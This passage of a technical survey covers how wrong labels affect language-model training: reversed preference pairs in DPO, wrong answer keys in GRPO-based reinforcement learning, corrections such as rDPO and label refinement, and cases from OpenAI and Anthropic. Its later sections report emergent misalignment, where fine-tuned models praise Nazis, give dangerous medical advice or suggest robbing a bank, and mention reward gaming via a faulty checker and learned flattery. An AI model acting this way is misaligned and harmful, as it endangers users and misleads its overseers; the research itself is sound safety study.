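|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Llama, HH-RLHF | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| | Llama, TL;DR | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| | Qwen, HH-RLHF | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 |
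| | Qwen, TL;DR | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 |
| Reward model | Llama, HH-RLHF | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| | Llama, TL;DR | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
| | Qwen, HH-RLHF | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
| | Qwen, TL;DR | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 |

Reversing a fifth of the pairs lowers DPO's score by 5 to 9 points, and reversing another fifth lowers it by 8 to 11 more. Even with 40% reversed, every DPO model still beats its starting model, so a developer who compared only those two would conclude that training had worked. The Qwen reward model did worse. After training with 40% of the HH-RLHF pairs reversed, it picked replies that lost to the default more often than they won.

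When the researchers used Qwen reward models for full reinforcement learning on HH-RLHF, the win rate was 55.0% with no added reversals, 54.0% with 20% and 48.5% with 40%. A one-point drop at 20% would be very hard to notice on 1,000 prompts.

The published datasets already contain errors, so the column with no added reversals is not a clean baseline. If a fifth of the original labels were wrong, reversing 20% of all pairs would raise the error rate to only 32%, because some reversals would correct existing errors. Reversing 40% would raise it to 44%, where the labels carry little information. Errors by the GPT-5 judge seem a smaller concern. When three people compared replies to 100 prompts for the Qwen model trained with DPO on HH-RLHF with 40% of pairs reversed, their average win rate was 62.6%, close to GPT-5's 62.0% on the same prompts.

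*RLTHF* provides some evidence of how much the original errors harmed training. It reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels and the 20% of TL;DR labels with which its reward model disagreed. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF, but only from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. Making labels more consistent with one another can also make them easier to learn, so the gain does not prove that all the reversed labels had been wrong.

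### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

A developer who knows the share e of reversed pairs can change the loss so that the errors cancel on average. L(A, B) is the ordinary loss when A is in the chosen field and B is in the rejected one. The new loss, averaged over correct and reversed labels, should equal L(better, worse), the loss that clean data would give.

Try a weighted sum, a × L(chosen, rejected) + b × L(rejected, chosen). The label is correct with probability 1 − e and reversed with probability e, so the average is

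[(1 − e)a + eb] × L(better, worse) + [ea + (1 − e)b] × L(worse, better).

For this to equal L(better, worse), the first bracket must be 1 and the second must be 0. The second condition gives b = −ea/(1 − e). Substituting that into the first gives a = (1 − e)/(1 − 2e), and so b = −e/(1 − 2e). The debiased loss is therefore

[(1 − e) × L(chosen, rejected) − e × L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2e).

With e = 0.2, this is 1.33 times the ordinary loss minus 0.33 times the loss with the fields swapped. In the worked example, it turns the observed 0.74 back into (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9 and restores the gap of 2.20.

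*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) introduced this version of DPO, called rDPO. An older method, conservative DPO, adds the swapped term instead of subtracting it. Conservative DPO makes the model more cautious, which can limit overfitting, but it moves the estimate further from the truth. In the example, it would shrink the gap from 1.05 to 0.59.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on a task where they could measure the true reward. GPT-2 Large continued the openings of film reviews, and a separate sentiment classifier scored how positive the results were. With 40% of the 10,000 training pairs reversed, the average score after 1,000 steps was 0.88 for DPO and 0.99 for rDPO, which matched DPO's score on clean data. Wang and colleagues found that, at 40% reversals, rDPO raised Llama's win rate from 69.8% to 84.4% on HH-RLHF and from 56.1% to 77.3% on TL;DR.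 When Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on TL;DR with 40% of pairs reversed, a GPT-5.1 judge preferred rDPO's summary on 52% of prompts and DPO's on 11%, and rated the rest as ties.

The correction adds e/(1 − 2e) to the weight w of every pair, so reversed pairs push the model even harder in the wrong direction. Because the steps are right only on average, rDPO needs more data. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds imply that it needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at a noise rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. At 50% the formula divides by zero, which is correct because the labels are then random.

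The derivation also uses a single value of e for every pair, so it requires that errors be random and that the developer know their rate. Suppose 20% of pairs in the dataset are reversed overall, but none on one topic. For a true preference of 0.9 on that topic, the correction gives (0.9 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1.17, which is not a probability. The loss then has no minimum, and training keeps widening the gap between the two replies for as long as it runs. On a topic where most pairs are reversed, the correction makes the model more confident in the wrong reply, as loss correction does in supervised fine-tuning.

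In practice the developer does not know e. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and testing each on examples left out of training. If those examples contain the same errors, the wrong value can score best. Wang and colleagues warn that a badly chosen e can make rDPO worse than ordinary DPO.

The UDPO loss needs only an upper limit on the error rate. It gives almost no weight to pairs that the model ranks very differently from the label, so it largely ignores suspected errors instead of subtracting their effect. On HH-RLHF with 40% of the labels reversed, Llama scored 85.6% with UDPO, slightly higher than with rDPO. The theory behind UDPO assumes that one reply in each pair is indisputably better, and that fewer than half the labels are wrong for any kind of pair.

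### Reversals that follow a pattern

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object that methods of this kind rely on strong and possibly unrealistic assumptions about how errors arise. They propose penalising confidence on pairs where the evidence is divided, which requires several votes or a probability for each pair. With a single yes-or-no label per pair, their loss is the same as DPO's.

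Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested what happens when the errors do follow a pattern. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on two versions of HH-RLHF. In one they reversed pairs at random, and in the other they chose which pairs to reverse by the length of the replies, so that the labels favoured short answers. They compared DPO with Dr.DPO, a noise-robust method that gives more weight to pairs whose labels the model already fits. Each score is the percentage of test pairs that the model's implied rewards ranked correctly, so 50% is chance.

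| Reversals | Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | DPO | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| | Dr.DPO | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| By length | DPO | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| | Dr.DPO | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |

When reversals are random, Dr.DPO beats DPO at every reversal rate. When they depend on length, it is well ahead of DPO at 10% but worse than both DPO and chance from 20% onwards. This is probably because "shorter is better" is an easy rule to learn. Once the model learns it, the reversed pairs fit well and gain weight, while the correct pairs that contradict the rule lose weight. Small-loss selection has the same weakness in supervised fine-tuning.

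DPO loses only 1 point when 10% of the pairs are reversed at random, but almost 12 when the same share is reversed by length. Its scores with length-based reversals rise and fall between 10% and 40%, so the exact figures are probably partly due to chance, but the difference from random reversals is too large to dismiss. Cho and colleagues' method, which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking is sensitive to small changes in the model, scored higher than DPO at 20%, with 58.3%. By 40% it had fallen to 52.0%, the same as DPO. They did not test rDPO, though its derivation gives no reason to expect it to cope with such errors.

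Some patterns of reversal do about as much damage as random reversals. Wang and colleagues also reversed pairs more often when a reward model had scored the two replies as nearly equal, where people would be most likely to make mistakes. DPO's win rate for Qwen on HH-RLHF was 68.7% with an average of 20% of pairs reversed and 56.4% with 40%, close to the 68.2% and 58.2% for random reversals. Mistakes on close calls probably don't give a model a simple rule to learn, whereas a preference for short replies does.

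### Two failures at OpenAI in 2019

Researchers encountered both kinds of error early. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes one of the first attempts to train a language model on human comparisons. Labellers picked the best of four pieces of text at a time. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then used it to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with reinforcement learning.

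In one experiment, researchers wanted a model to continue stories in a positive tone. While reorganising the code, they introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever the labellers liked least. The labels were correct, but the effect was the same as reversing every comparison, which turns a reward gap of 2.20 between two responses into −2.20. Flipping the reward would normally produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for drifting from the original model, so the text stayed fluent. The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They later suggested giving labellers a way to stop a run, like the cord that workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull.

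The other case involved summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. OpenAI asked labellers to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing about copying. Checking a copied sentence is much quicker than checking a new one, and the labellers came to prefer summaries that lifted whole sentences from the source. After 60,000 comparisons, the model had learned to do the same. Only 2.5% of the sentences in its news summaries were new, compared with 96.7% in summaries written by people. For Reddit posts, the figures were 29.0% and 98.9%.

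Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries from this model accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original GPT-2. But the labellers strongly preferred copied sentences to the human summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the main point. Many of those comparisons were reversed by the standard OpenAI had meant to apply.

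Anyone who read a single output would have noticed the sign error, and correcting the code fixed it. The preference for copying was much harder to spot because the labels were consistent and the labellers rated the model's summaries very highly. Collecting more comparisons from the same people would have reinforced it, just as training on users' approval can reinforce flattery, a problem OpenAI faced with ChatGPT in 2025. The evidence of a problem came from counting the copied sentences and from the researchers' own reading of the summaries, neither of which depended on the labellers.

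## Wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning and preference training show a model the text it should move towards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts at a problem, and the answer key is used only to determine which attempts earn a reward. The model can therefore learn a wrong answer from the key only if it produces that answer itself. Whether it does depends on both the model and the key, which helps to explain why experiments on wrong keys have reached very different conclusions.

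### From a key to a training signal

Most RLVR uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, often 8 or 16. Attempt i gets a reward r_i of 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then calculates an advantage, which measures how well the attempt did compared with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

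Training makes every token of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to its size. A limit called the clip removes the incentive to move a token's probability by more than a set percentage, commonly 20%, from its value when the model wrote the attempt.

Suppose a geometry problem's correct answer is 24 but its key is 48, and the model makes eight attempts, of which two end in 48 and six in 24. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The two wrong attempts get an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and the six correct ones get (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes 48 more likely and 24 less likely.

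In general, if a share p of the attempts matches the key, the matching ones get √((1 − p)/p) and the others get −√(p/(1 − p)):

| Attempts ending in 48 | Advantage of each 48 | Advantage of each 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

A rare match is reinforced most strongly, so an answer that the model gives only once in eight tries can quickly become common. If none of the eight attempts ends in 48, or all of them do, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. When all eight end in 48, the model has fully learned the wrong answer, and its rewards are the same as those for a problem it has mastered.

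### Active and inactive wrong keys

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label active if the model can produce its answer, and inactive if the model gives that answer a probability of zero. A language model gives almost any number some small probability, so in practice the difference is one of degree. If the model answers 48 with probability m, the probability that at least one of eight attempts matches the key is 1 − (1 − m)⁸, which is 8% for m = 0.01 and 57% for m = 0.1. Over ten passes through the data, even the 1% answer would have about a 55% chance of turning up, and a single match would get the advantage of +2.65.

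Typing errors, such as 112 for 102, are probably inactive most of the time, because few lines of reasoning lead to them. Keys that a language model wrote are more likely to be active, since the model in training may well make the same mistakes. Keys that contain a common human mistake, such as forgetting to halve the base times the height when finding a triangle's area, are also more likely to be active.

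An inactive key wastes a problem and the computing time spent on it. Some variants of GRPO, such as DAPO, discard groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. This filter removes inactive keys, along with problems that are too easy or too hard. Active keys pass the filter because they produce a mixture of rewards.

Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of error on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, using 800 mathematics problems. For inactive errors, they replaced answer keys with strings that the model was unlikely to write. For active errors, they replaced keys during training with wrong answers that the model had just given. Before training, the model averaged 24.8% on six mathematics tests. With 10% of keys wrong, training raised the average to 44.5% if the errors were inactive and 38.2% if they were active. With 90% wrong, the model still averaged 36.2% after training with inactive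 errors, although only 80 problems had correct keys. With active errors, it averaged 21.7%, lower than before training.

### The case that wrong rewards do little harm

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its accuracy rose by 29.1 percentage points with correct answer keys, and by 24.1 points when they used only keys they believed to be wrong. It rose by 21.4 points with random rewards, and by 13.8 points when they rewarded any answer in the required format.

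Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards for a random share of questions, so that correct attempts got 0 and wrong ones got 1. Gupta and Joshi report the results in their survey of RLVR. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. With 50% flipped, the model did not learn.

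A model can tolerate so many random flips because correct attempts are still rewarded more often than wrong ones when the error rate is below 50%. If the error rate is e, a correct attempt gets a reward with probability 1 − e and a wrong attempt with probability e. The difference is 1 − 2e, the same factor by which random errors shrink a model's margins in supervised fine-tuning. At an error rate of 40% the difference is 0.2, and at 50% it is zero.

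Rad, Filom and colleagues, in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), developed this into a theory of how accuracy changes during training. The important quantity is

J = 1 − (share of wrong attempts that get a reward) − (share of correct attempts that get none).

If J is positive, errors slow learning. If J is zero, accuracy drifts, and if it is negative, training makes the model worse. The theory leaves out much that matters in practice. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards, even though J was still positive, at 0.4.

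For a single problem with a wrong key, no correct attempt gets a reward, so the last term is 1 and J equals minus the share of wrong attempts that match the key. J is therefore zero for an inactive key and negative for an active one. The model can't learn the right answer from that problem, however much computing time the developer uses. If it learns the answer, it does so from other problems.

Random rewards are stranger, because J is zero and the model should learn nothing on average. The explanation in *Spurious Rewards* is that GRPO's clip favours what the model already tends to write. If a token's probability is 0.9, it can rise by at most 11%, so the clip's upper limit never cuts off an increase. The lower limit can still cut off a decrease. Increases and decreases from random rewards would otherwise cancel out, so the clipped decreases leave a slight push towards likely tokens. Qwen2.5-Math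 often reasons in the style of code, and the push may strengthen that useful habit.

Other researchers dispute this account. Gupta and Joshi describe one study that found the clipping bias too weak to explain the gains, and another in which the researchers suspect the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Qwen's developers acknowledge possible contamination from MATH, the larger collection that includes MATH-500, in their technical report.

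Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, reported for models before training with official or standardised results, and found discrepancies. If a model's starting score is too low because the prompt was poor, training can raise it just by teaching the model to format its answers properly.

A later experiment supports the idea that random rewards mostly bring out abilities the model already has. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2, an open model, with random rewards on meaningless sequences of tokens. One version put an instruction to solve a mathematics problem before each sequence, and the other used the sequence alone. Their results differed sharply, although the rewards contained no information about correctness in either version.

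### The case that wrong keys are destructive

Zhu and Kang read 20 of the supposedly wrong keys that Shao and colleagues had used and found that 8 were correct. The keys were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checking program had marked as different from the official ones. Some problems had more than one right answer, and the official key listed only one. In other cases, the program had failed to match two forms of the same answer.

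They then checked the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed every correct answer it could find for each problem, and a program and a GPT-5 judge compared the supposedly wrong keys with this list. The researchers inspected samples of 100 and improved the judge's instructions until a fresh sample contained no errors. They removed the 16.4% of keys found to be correct, which left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

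Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 after training on these problems than after training on correct keys. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, two other sets of competition problems. Some of those problems came out after the model did, so it can't have memorised them. Rewarding only the answer's format worked slightly better than using the wrong keys. The wrong keys were very easy to learn because they came from the model's own mistakes. The average training reward was 149% higher with them than with correct keys.

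Zhu and Kang also replaced the keys with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level. A random number should nearly always be an inactive key, so the damage may have come from occasional lucky matches. In Zhu and Kang's groups of 16, a single match gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the other attempts gets −0.26. With no correct keys to offset them, these occasional large updates would all reward guessing.

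Two further studies help to show how much the effect of errors depends on their type. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added random errors to the rewards for programming tasks. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced answer keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, so that the wrong keys rewarded the model as often as possible.

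| Study | Errors | Model | Result by share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Rewards flipped at random | Qwen2.5-7B | 40%: 3.8 points below clean training; 50%: no learning |
| Plesner and colleagues | Random reward errors, programming | Qwen3 8B | Up to 20%: within 1 point of clean training; 30%: within about 2 |
| *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* | Model's commonest wrong answer as key | Qwen models | Up to 70%: gains persist in mathematics and science |
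| | | Llama | 50% and above: worse results in both subjects |
| Zhu and Kang | Starting model's wrong answers as keys | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10%: 1.5 points lost; 100%: 9.8 points lost |

Zhu and Kang found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, and saw no level at which the errors were harmless. Plesner and colleagues caution that, given the uncertainty in their results, the losses could be larger than the averages they report.

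### How much of the disagreement remains

Much of the dispute comes from different comparisons. Shao and colleagues mainly compared the trained model with the starting model, while Zhu and Kang compared it with a model trained on correct keys. Zhu and Kang also confirmed that some models improve with wrong keys. Their model, trained only on wrong keys, answered more problems correctly on the first try than the starting model did, although it solved fewer when given several tries per problem. But wrong keys were not nearly as good as correct ones, as had been suggested. Once Zhu and Kang had removed the correct keys from the "wrong" set, the gap on MATH-500 between models trained on wrong and correct keys grew from 5 points to 9.

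*Spurious Rewards* is probably best read as a warning about how researchers interpret benchmark gains. Shao and colleagues claimed improvement only for certain models. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with the same rewards, and that the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025. A developer who sees a Qwen model improve during RLVR can't conclude from this that the answer keys are right.

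Lv and colleagues also have a good defence, since they set out to study reward models, whose errors can be scattered. But a wrong answer key always rewards the same wrong answer, whereas random flips reward whatever else the model happened to write. Zhu and Kang similarly object that random flips model RLVR poorly, because its checking programs normally give the same verdict on the same answer.

Even when errors are random, their rate alone is a poor predictor of the harm they do. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping 10% of individual rewards in programming tasks lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, more than flipping 15% of whole groups did. The GRPO formula may explain why. If all eight attempts at an easy task are correct, flipping the whole group leaves the rewards equal, so the model learns nothing. Flipping just one reward gives that correct attempt an advantage of −2.65, which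 trains the model away from it.

Errors that follow a pattern across problems could be worse than any of these. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The fault there was in the checker, but faulty answer keys might have a similar effect. If a script stripped the minus sign from every key, the model could learn to drop minus signs even on problems it had never seen.

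### Real errors in BIRD

Most of these experiments use artificial errors, often at rates far above those of a typical dataset. The strongest evidence on real errors comes from BIRD, the collection of database questions. Zhu and Kang had found and corrected errors in 62% of a sample of 600 questions, and they trained five models on the original sample and on the corrected version. The models had 32 billion to 685 billion parameters and included DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its query returned the same result as the recorded query.

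The models trained on the original labels scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. Zhu and Kang tested them on a separate set of BIRD questions in which other researchers had corrected about a third of the labels. On the uncorrected test, some models would have received credit for reproducing the dataset's mistakes.

The loss is about as large as the loss from replacing every mathematics key with a wrong answer, even though 38% of the original BIRD labels were correct. Many BIRD errors probably come from misreading an ambiguous question, and a model can easily misread it the same way, which would make the wrong key active. The sample was small, though, and each model went through it ten times, so the figures may not carry over to a large dataset that a model trains on only once or twice. The mathematics results suggest that a model trained on a dataset with 10% wrong keys, far fewer than BIRD has,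 would lose perhaps a point or two, which a developer could easily miss.

### Why corrections for average noise fail

Researchers have proposed corrections to GRPO similar to the debiased losses for preference training. The simplest one replaces each reward r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b),

where a is the share of wrong attempts that get a reward and b is the share of correct attempts that get none. If both are 20%, a reward of 1 becomes 1.33 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.33. On average over the dataset, correct attempts then score 1 and wrong ones score 0.

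This doesn't help with the geometry problem. The attempts ending in 48 now score 1.33 and those ending in 24 score −0.33, so training still favours 48. The correction treats every reward as slightly unreliable, whereas the key is completely wrong for this problem and correct for most others.

Zhu and Kang tested a related correction called PGFC and gave it the true noise rate, which a developer would normally have to estimate. They also tested four other variants of GRPO designed to make training more stable. With 50% of the mathematics keys wrong, none of the five improved on ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct keys. On BIRD, models trained with PGFC scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on the corrected data.

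Such corrections can work when the errors fit their assumptions. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, and the same forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. But in the studies they reviewed up to September 2026, re-checking the labels was the only remedy that worked for wrong keys.

### Replacing keys during training

Yang and colleagues' method, online label refinement, is meant to identify individual wrong keys. It relies on problems having solution steps in common. When a model learns from a correctly labelled problem how to find the area of a triangle, it also becomes more likely to answer 24 on the mislabelled one. The small addition model in Du and colleagues' experiment similarly gave correct totals for mislabelled sums before it memorised the wrong totals.

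The researchers derive a condition for this to happen. Let ρ be the share of wrong keys, and let G_c and G_n be the average size of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled problems. Let γ measure how far a step towards the right answer on one problem also raises the right answer on another. If the model starts out favouring the right answers, they keep gaining on the wrong ones early in training as long as

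γ(1 − ρ)G_c > ρG_n.

For example, if the advantages are equally large on both kinds of problem and γ is 0.5, the condition holds for noise rates below one third.

The method records the model's most frequent answer to each problem on every pass, along with the share of attempts that gave it. After the first few passes, it replaces the key with this answer if the share has been rising fast enough and the answer has been the most frequent on more passes than any other. Suppose that 24 is the most frequent answer to the geometry problem on five passes, given in 3, 4, 5, 5 and 6 of the eight attempts. The best-fitting line through these shares rises by 0.0875 per pass, which is above the threshold of 0.05, so 24 replaces 48 as the key.

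The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on the six mathematics tests, with and without label refinement.

| Wrong keys | Inactive, GRPO alone | Inactive, with refinement | Active, GRPO alone | Active, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

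In the run with 50% active errors, more than 90% of the majority answers that the method selected were correct. Small-loss selection, a common remedy in supervised fine-tuning, scored only 18.1% in the same conditions. In GRPO a problem can have a low loss because all the attempts got the same reward, so small-loss selection tends to choose problems from which the model learns nothing.

The gains from label refinement are sensitive to its threshold. With 50% active errors, label refinement scored 41.9% at a threshold of 0.05, but 35.4% at 0.025 and 36.8% at 0.075. GRPO alone scored 35.5%. The gains were also smaller on a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, which improved from 40.5% to 41.7% with active errors and from 46.8% to 47.1% with inactive ones. A developer without a trusted test set would have no good way to choose the threshold, and might get little benefit.

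Replacing keys with majority answers also risks teaching the model its own mistakes. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) used majority answers as the only keys. Accuracy improved at first, then fell rapidly as wrong majorities reinforced themselves. Training stayed stable when the researchers masked the wrong majority answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the answers a model gives very often are mostly right and its rare answers are mostly wrong, but those in between could be either. Label refinement's two conditions should filter out many of these doubtful cases, but they can't detect a mistake the model makes consistently and with growing confidence.

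Yang and colleagues' results do not refute Zhu and Kang's, because the two studies introduced errors differently. Zhu and Kang fixed their wrong keys before training began, whereas Yang and colleagues created active errors during training from the model's current wrong answers. If the wrong key for a problem changes from one pass to the next, no single wrong answer is consistently reinforced, and the right answer may more easily become the majority. Yang and colleagues also trained their models only on mathematics problems. On BIRD, the model may share the annotators' misreadings, so its majority answer could often match the wrong label.

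### The answer 48 in Claude Opus 4.6

The geometry problem with the answer 24 and the key 48 is a real case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model released in February, describes a problem about the area of a triangle in the model's training data. The key was wrong, so the model got a higher reward for answering 48. Because 48 is exactly twice 24, a model could easily reach it by mistake in some early attempts, so the key was probably active.

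In a later attempt, the model reached the equation −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, and wrote 48. It flagged the mistake, then repeatedly worked out 24 and wrote 48 again. Its reasoning included the line "I keep writing 48 by accident", followed by outbursts in capital letters. The final solution derived 24 correctly and then gave the area as 48 cm². Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing" and often saw it on problems whose keys were wrong.

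Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity to find out where 48 came from. An attribution graph, which traces the internal features that contribute to an output, led back to a feature that promotes the answer 48 and was already active while the model read the problem, before it began reasoning. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's internal activity in words. For a token in the problem statement, it described a classic geometry problem with 48 as the standard answer. Both results suggest that the model had memorised the wrong answer and linked it to the problem's wording, but could still solve the problem.

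Features that Anthropic associates with panic, anxiety and frustration were also active in some of these episodes. The company reports the case in its welfare assessment of the model, and says it is uncertain whether the concept of welfare applies to Claude.

In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, revised the explanation. The model also thrashed over things with no answer key, such as variable names in code. Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences in general can cause the behaviour, and that wrong keys are one source of such sequences. It estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts, around 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. The model usually recovered and gave the right answer, but it occasionally gave up and returned an empty one.

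Anthropic saw no distress of this kind when people used Opus 4.6 in ordinary pilot tests, and doesn't expect thrashing to appear often in real use of either model. This is plausible, since users rarely submit the exact problems a model trained on. But thrashing could be rare even if many keys were wrong, because it appears only when the model's reasoning contradicts the answer it has memorised. If a wrong key matches a mistake the model already tends to make, as in Zhu and Kang's mathematics data, the reasoning and the answer agree and the transcript looks normal.

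## When wrong answers on one subject change behaviour on others

Most of the label errors described so far damage the task the labels belong to. But under some conditions, training on wrong answers about one subject also makes a model harmful or deceptive on subjects its training data never mentions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They have usually produced it with deliberately bad data, so judging whether accidental errors can cause it too requires further evidence.

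### From insecure code to bad advice

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no warning. The model then praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

A model trained on secure answers to the same requests behaved normally. So did a model trained on the same insecure code when the training requests asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) explains that the original team suspected the apparent intention behind an answer matters, since insecure code for a class doesn't imply a malicious author. But the paper also reports that a newer model, GPT-4.1, gave misaligned answers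 7.1% of the time after training on the classroom version, though only when the test questions came with similar classroom wording.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary wrong answers. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtle ones included more technical detail and were harder to spot.

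The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then tested each copy on 44 prompts, most of them unrelated to its training subject. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers caused misalignment and none of the correct sets did, so fine-tuning on generated advice alone was not enough to cause it. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

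Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The scoring may partly explain this difference. Models trained on obvious errors gave absurd answers more often, and the researchers classed these as incoherent and replaced them with new samples. But the subtle errors, which are harder for a reviewer to notice, were clearly no safer.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. The researchers trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and it became misaligned in several fields, although it had no wrong answers to imitate.

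### Why the effect might spread

Wang and colleagues propose that the effect comes from personas, the kinds of character a model learns to imitate from its original training text. These include careful doctors, but also swindlers and satirists. When a model is fine-tuned on wrong answers, strengthening a careless or malicious persona makes those answers more probable, which lowers the training loss. The same persona also gives bad answers on other subjects.

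A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the model is a mixture of a careful persona with a weight of 0.99 and a careless one with a weight of 0.01. The careful persona would give a particular wrong answer with probability 0.001, and the careless one with probability 0.2. The model's probability for that answer is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.00299.

The careless persona contributes 0.002 of this, or 67%. If a softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into proportions, produces the weights, the gradient that raises the careless persona's score is this share minus the persona's current weight, or 0.67 − 0.01 = 0.66.

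Suppose instead that the mistake is an understandable one, which the careful persona would make with probability 0.02. The careless persona then contributes only 9% of the total, and the gradient is 0.08, about an eighth as large. On this account, wrong answers that a competent person might give should change a model's general behaviour much less than answers that only a careless or malicious person would give.

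Correct answers shift weight back towards the careful persona. If the careful persona answers correctly with probability 0.9 and the careless one with probability 0.3, training on data with glaring errors in 5% of examples eventually brings the careless persona's weight to about 7%. With such errors in 25% of examples, its weight reaches about 37%.

Real training can also change the model's answers on the one subject without changing its general behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Soligo and colleagues argue that the broad change is easier to induce than this narrow one.

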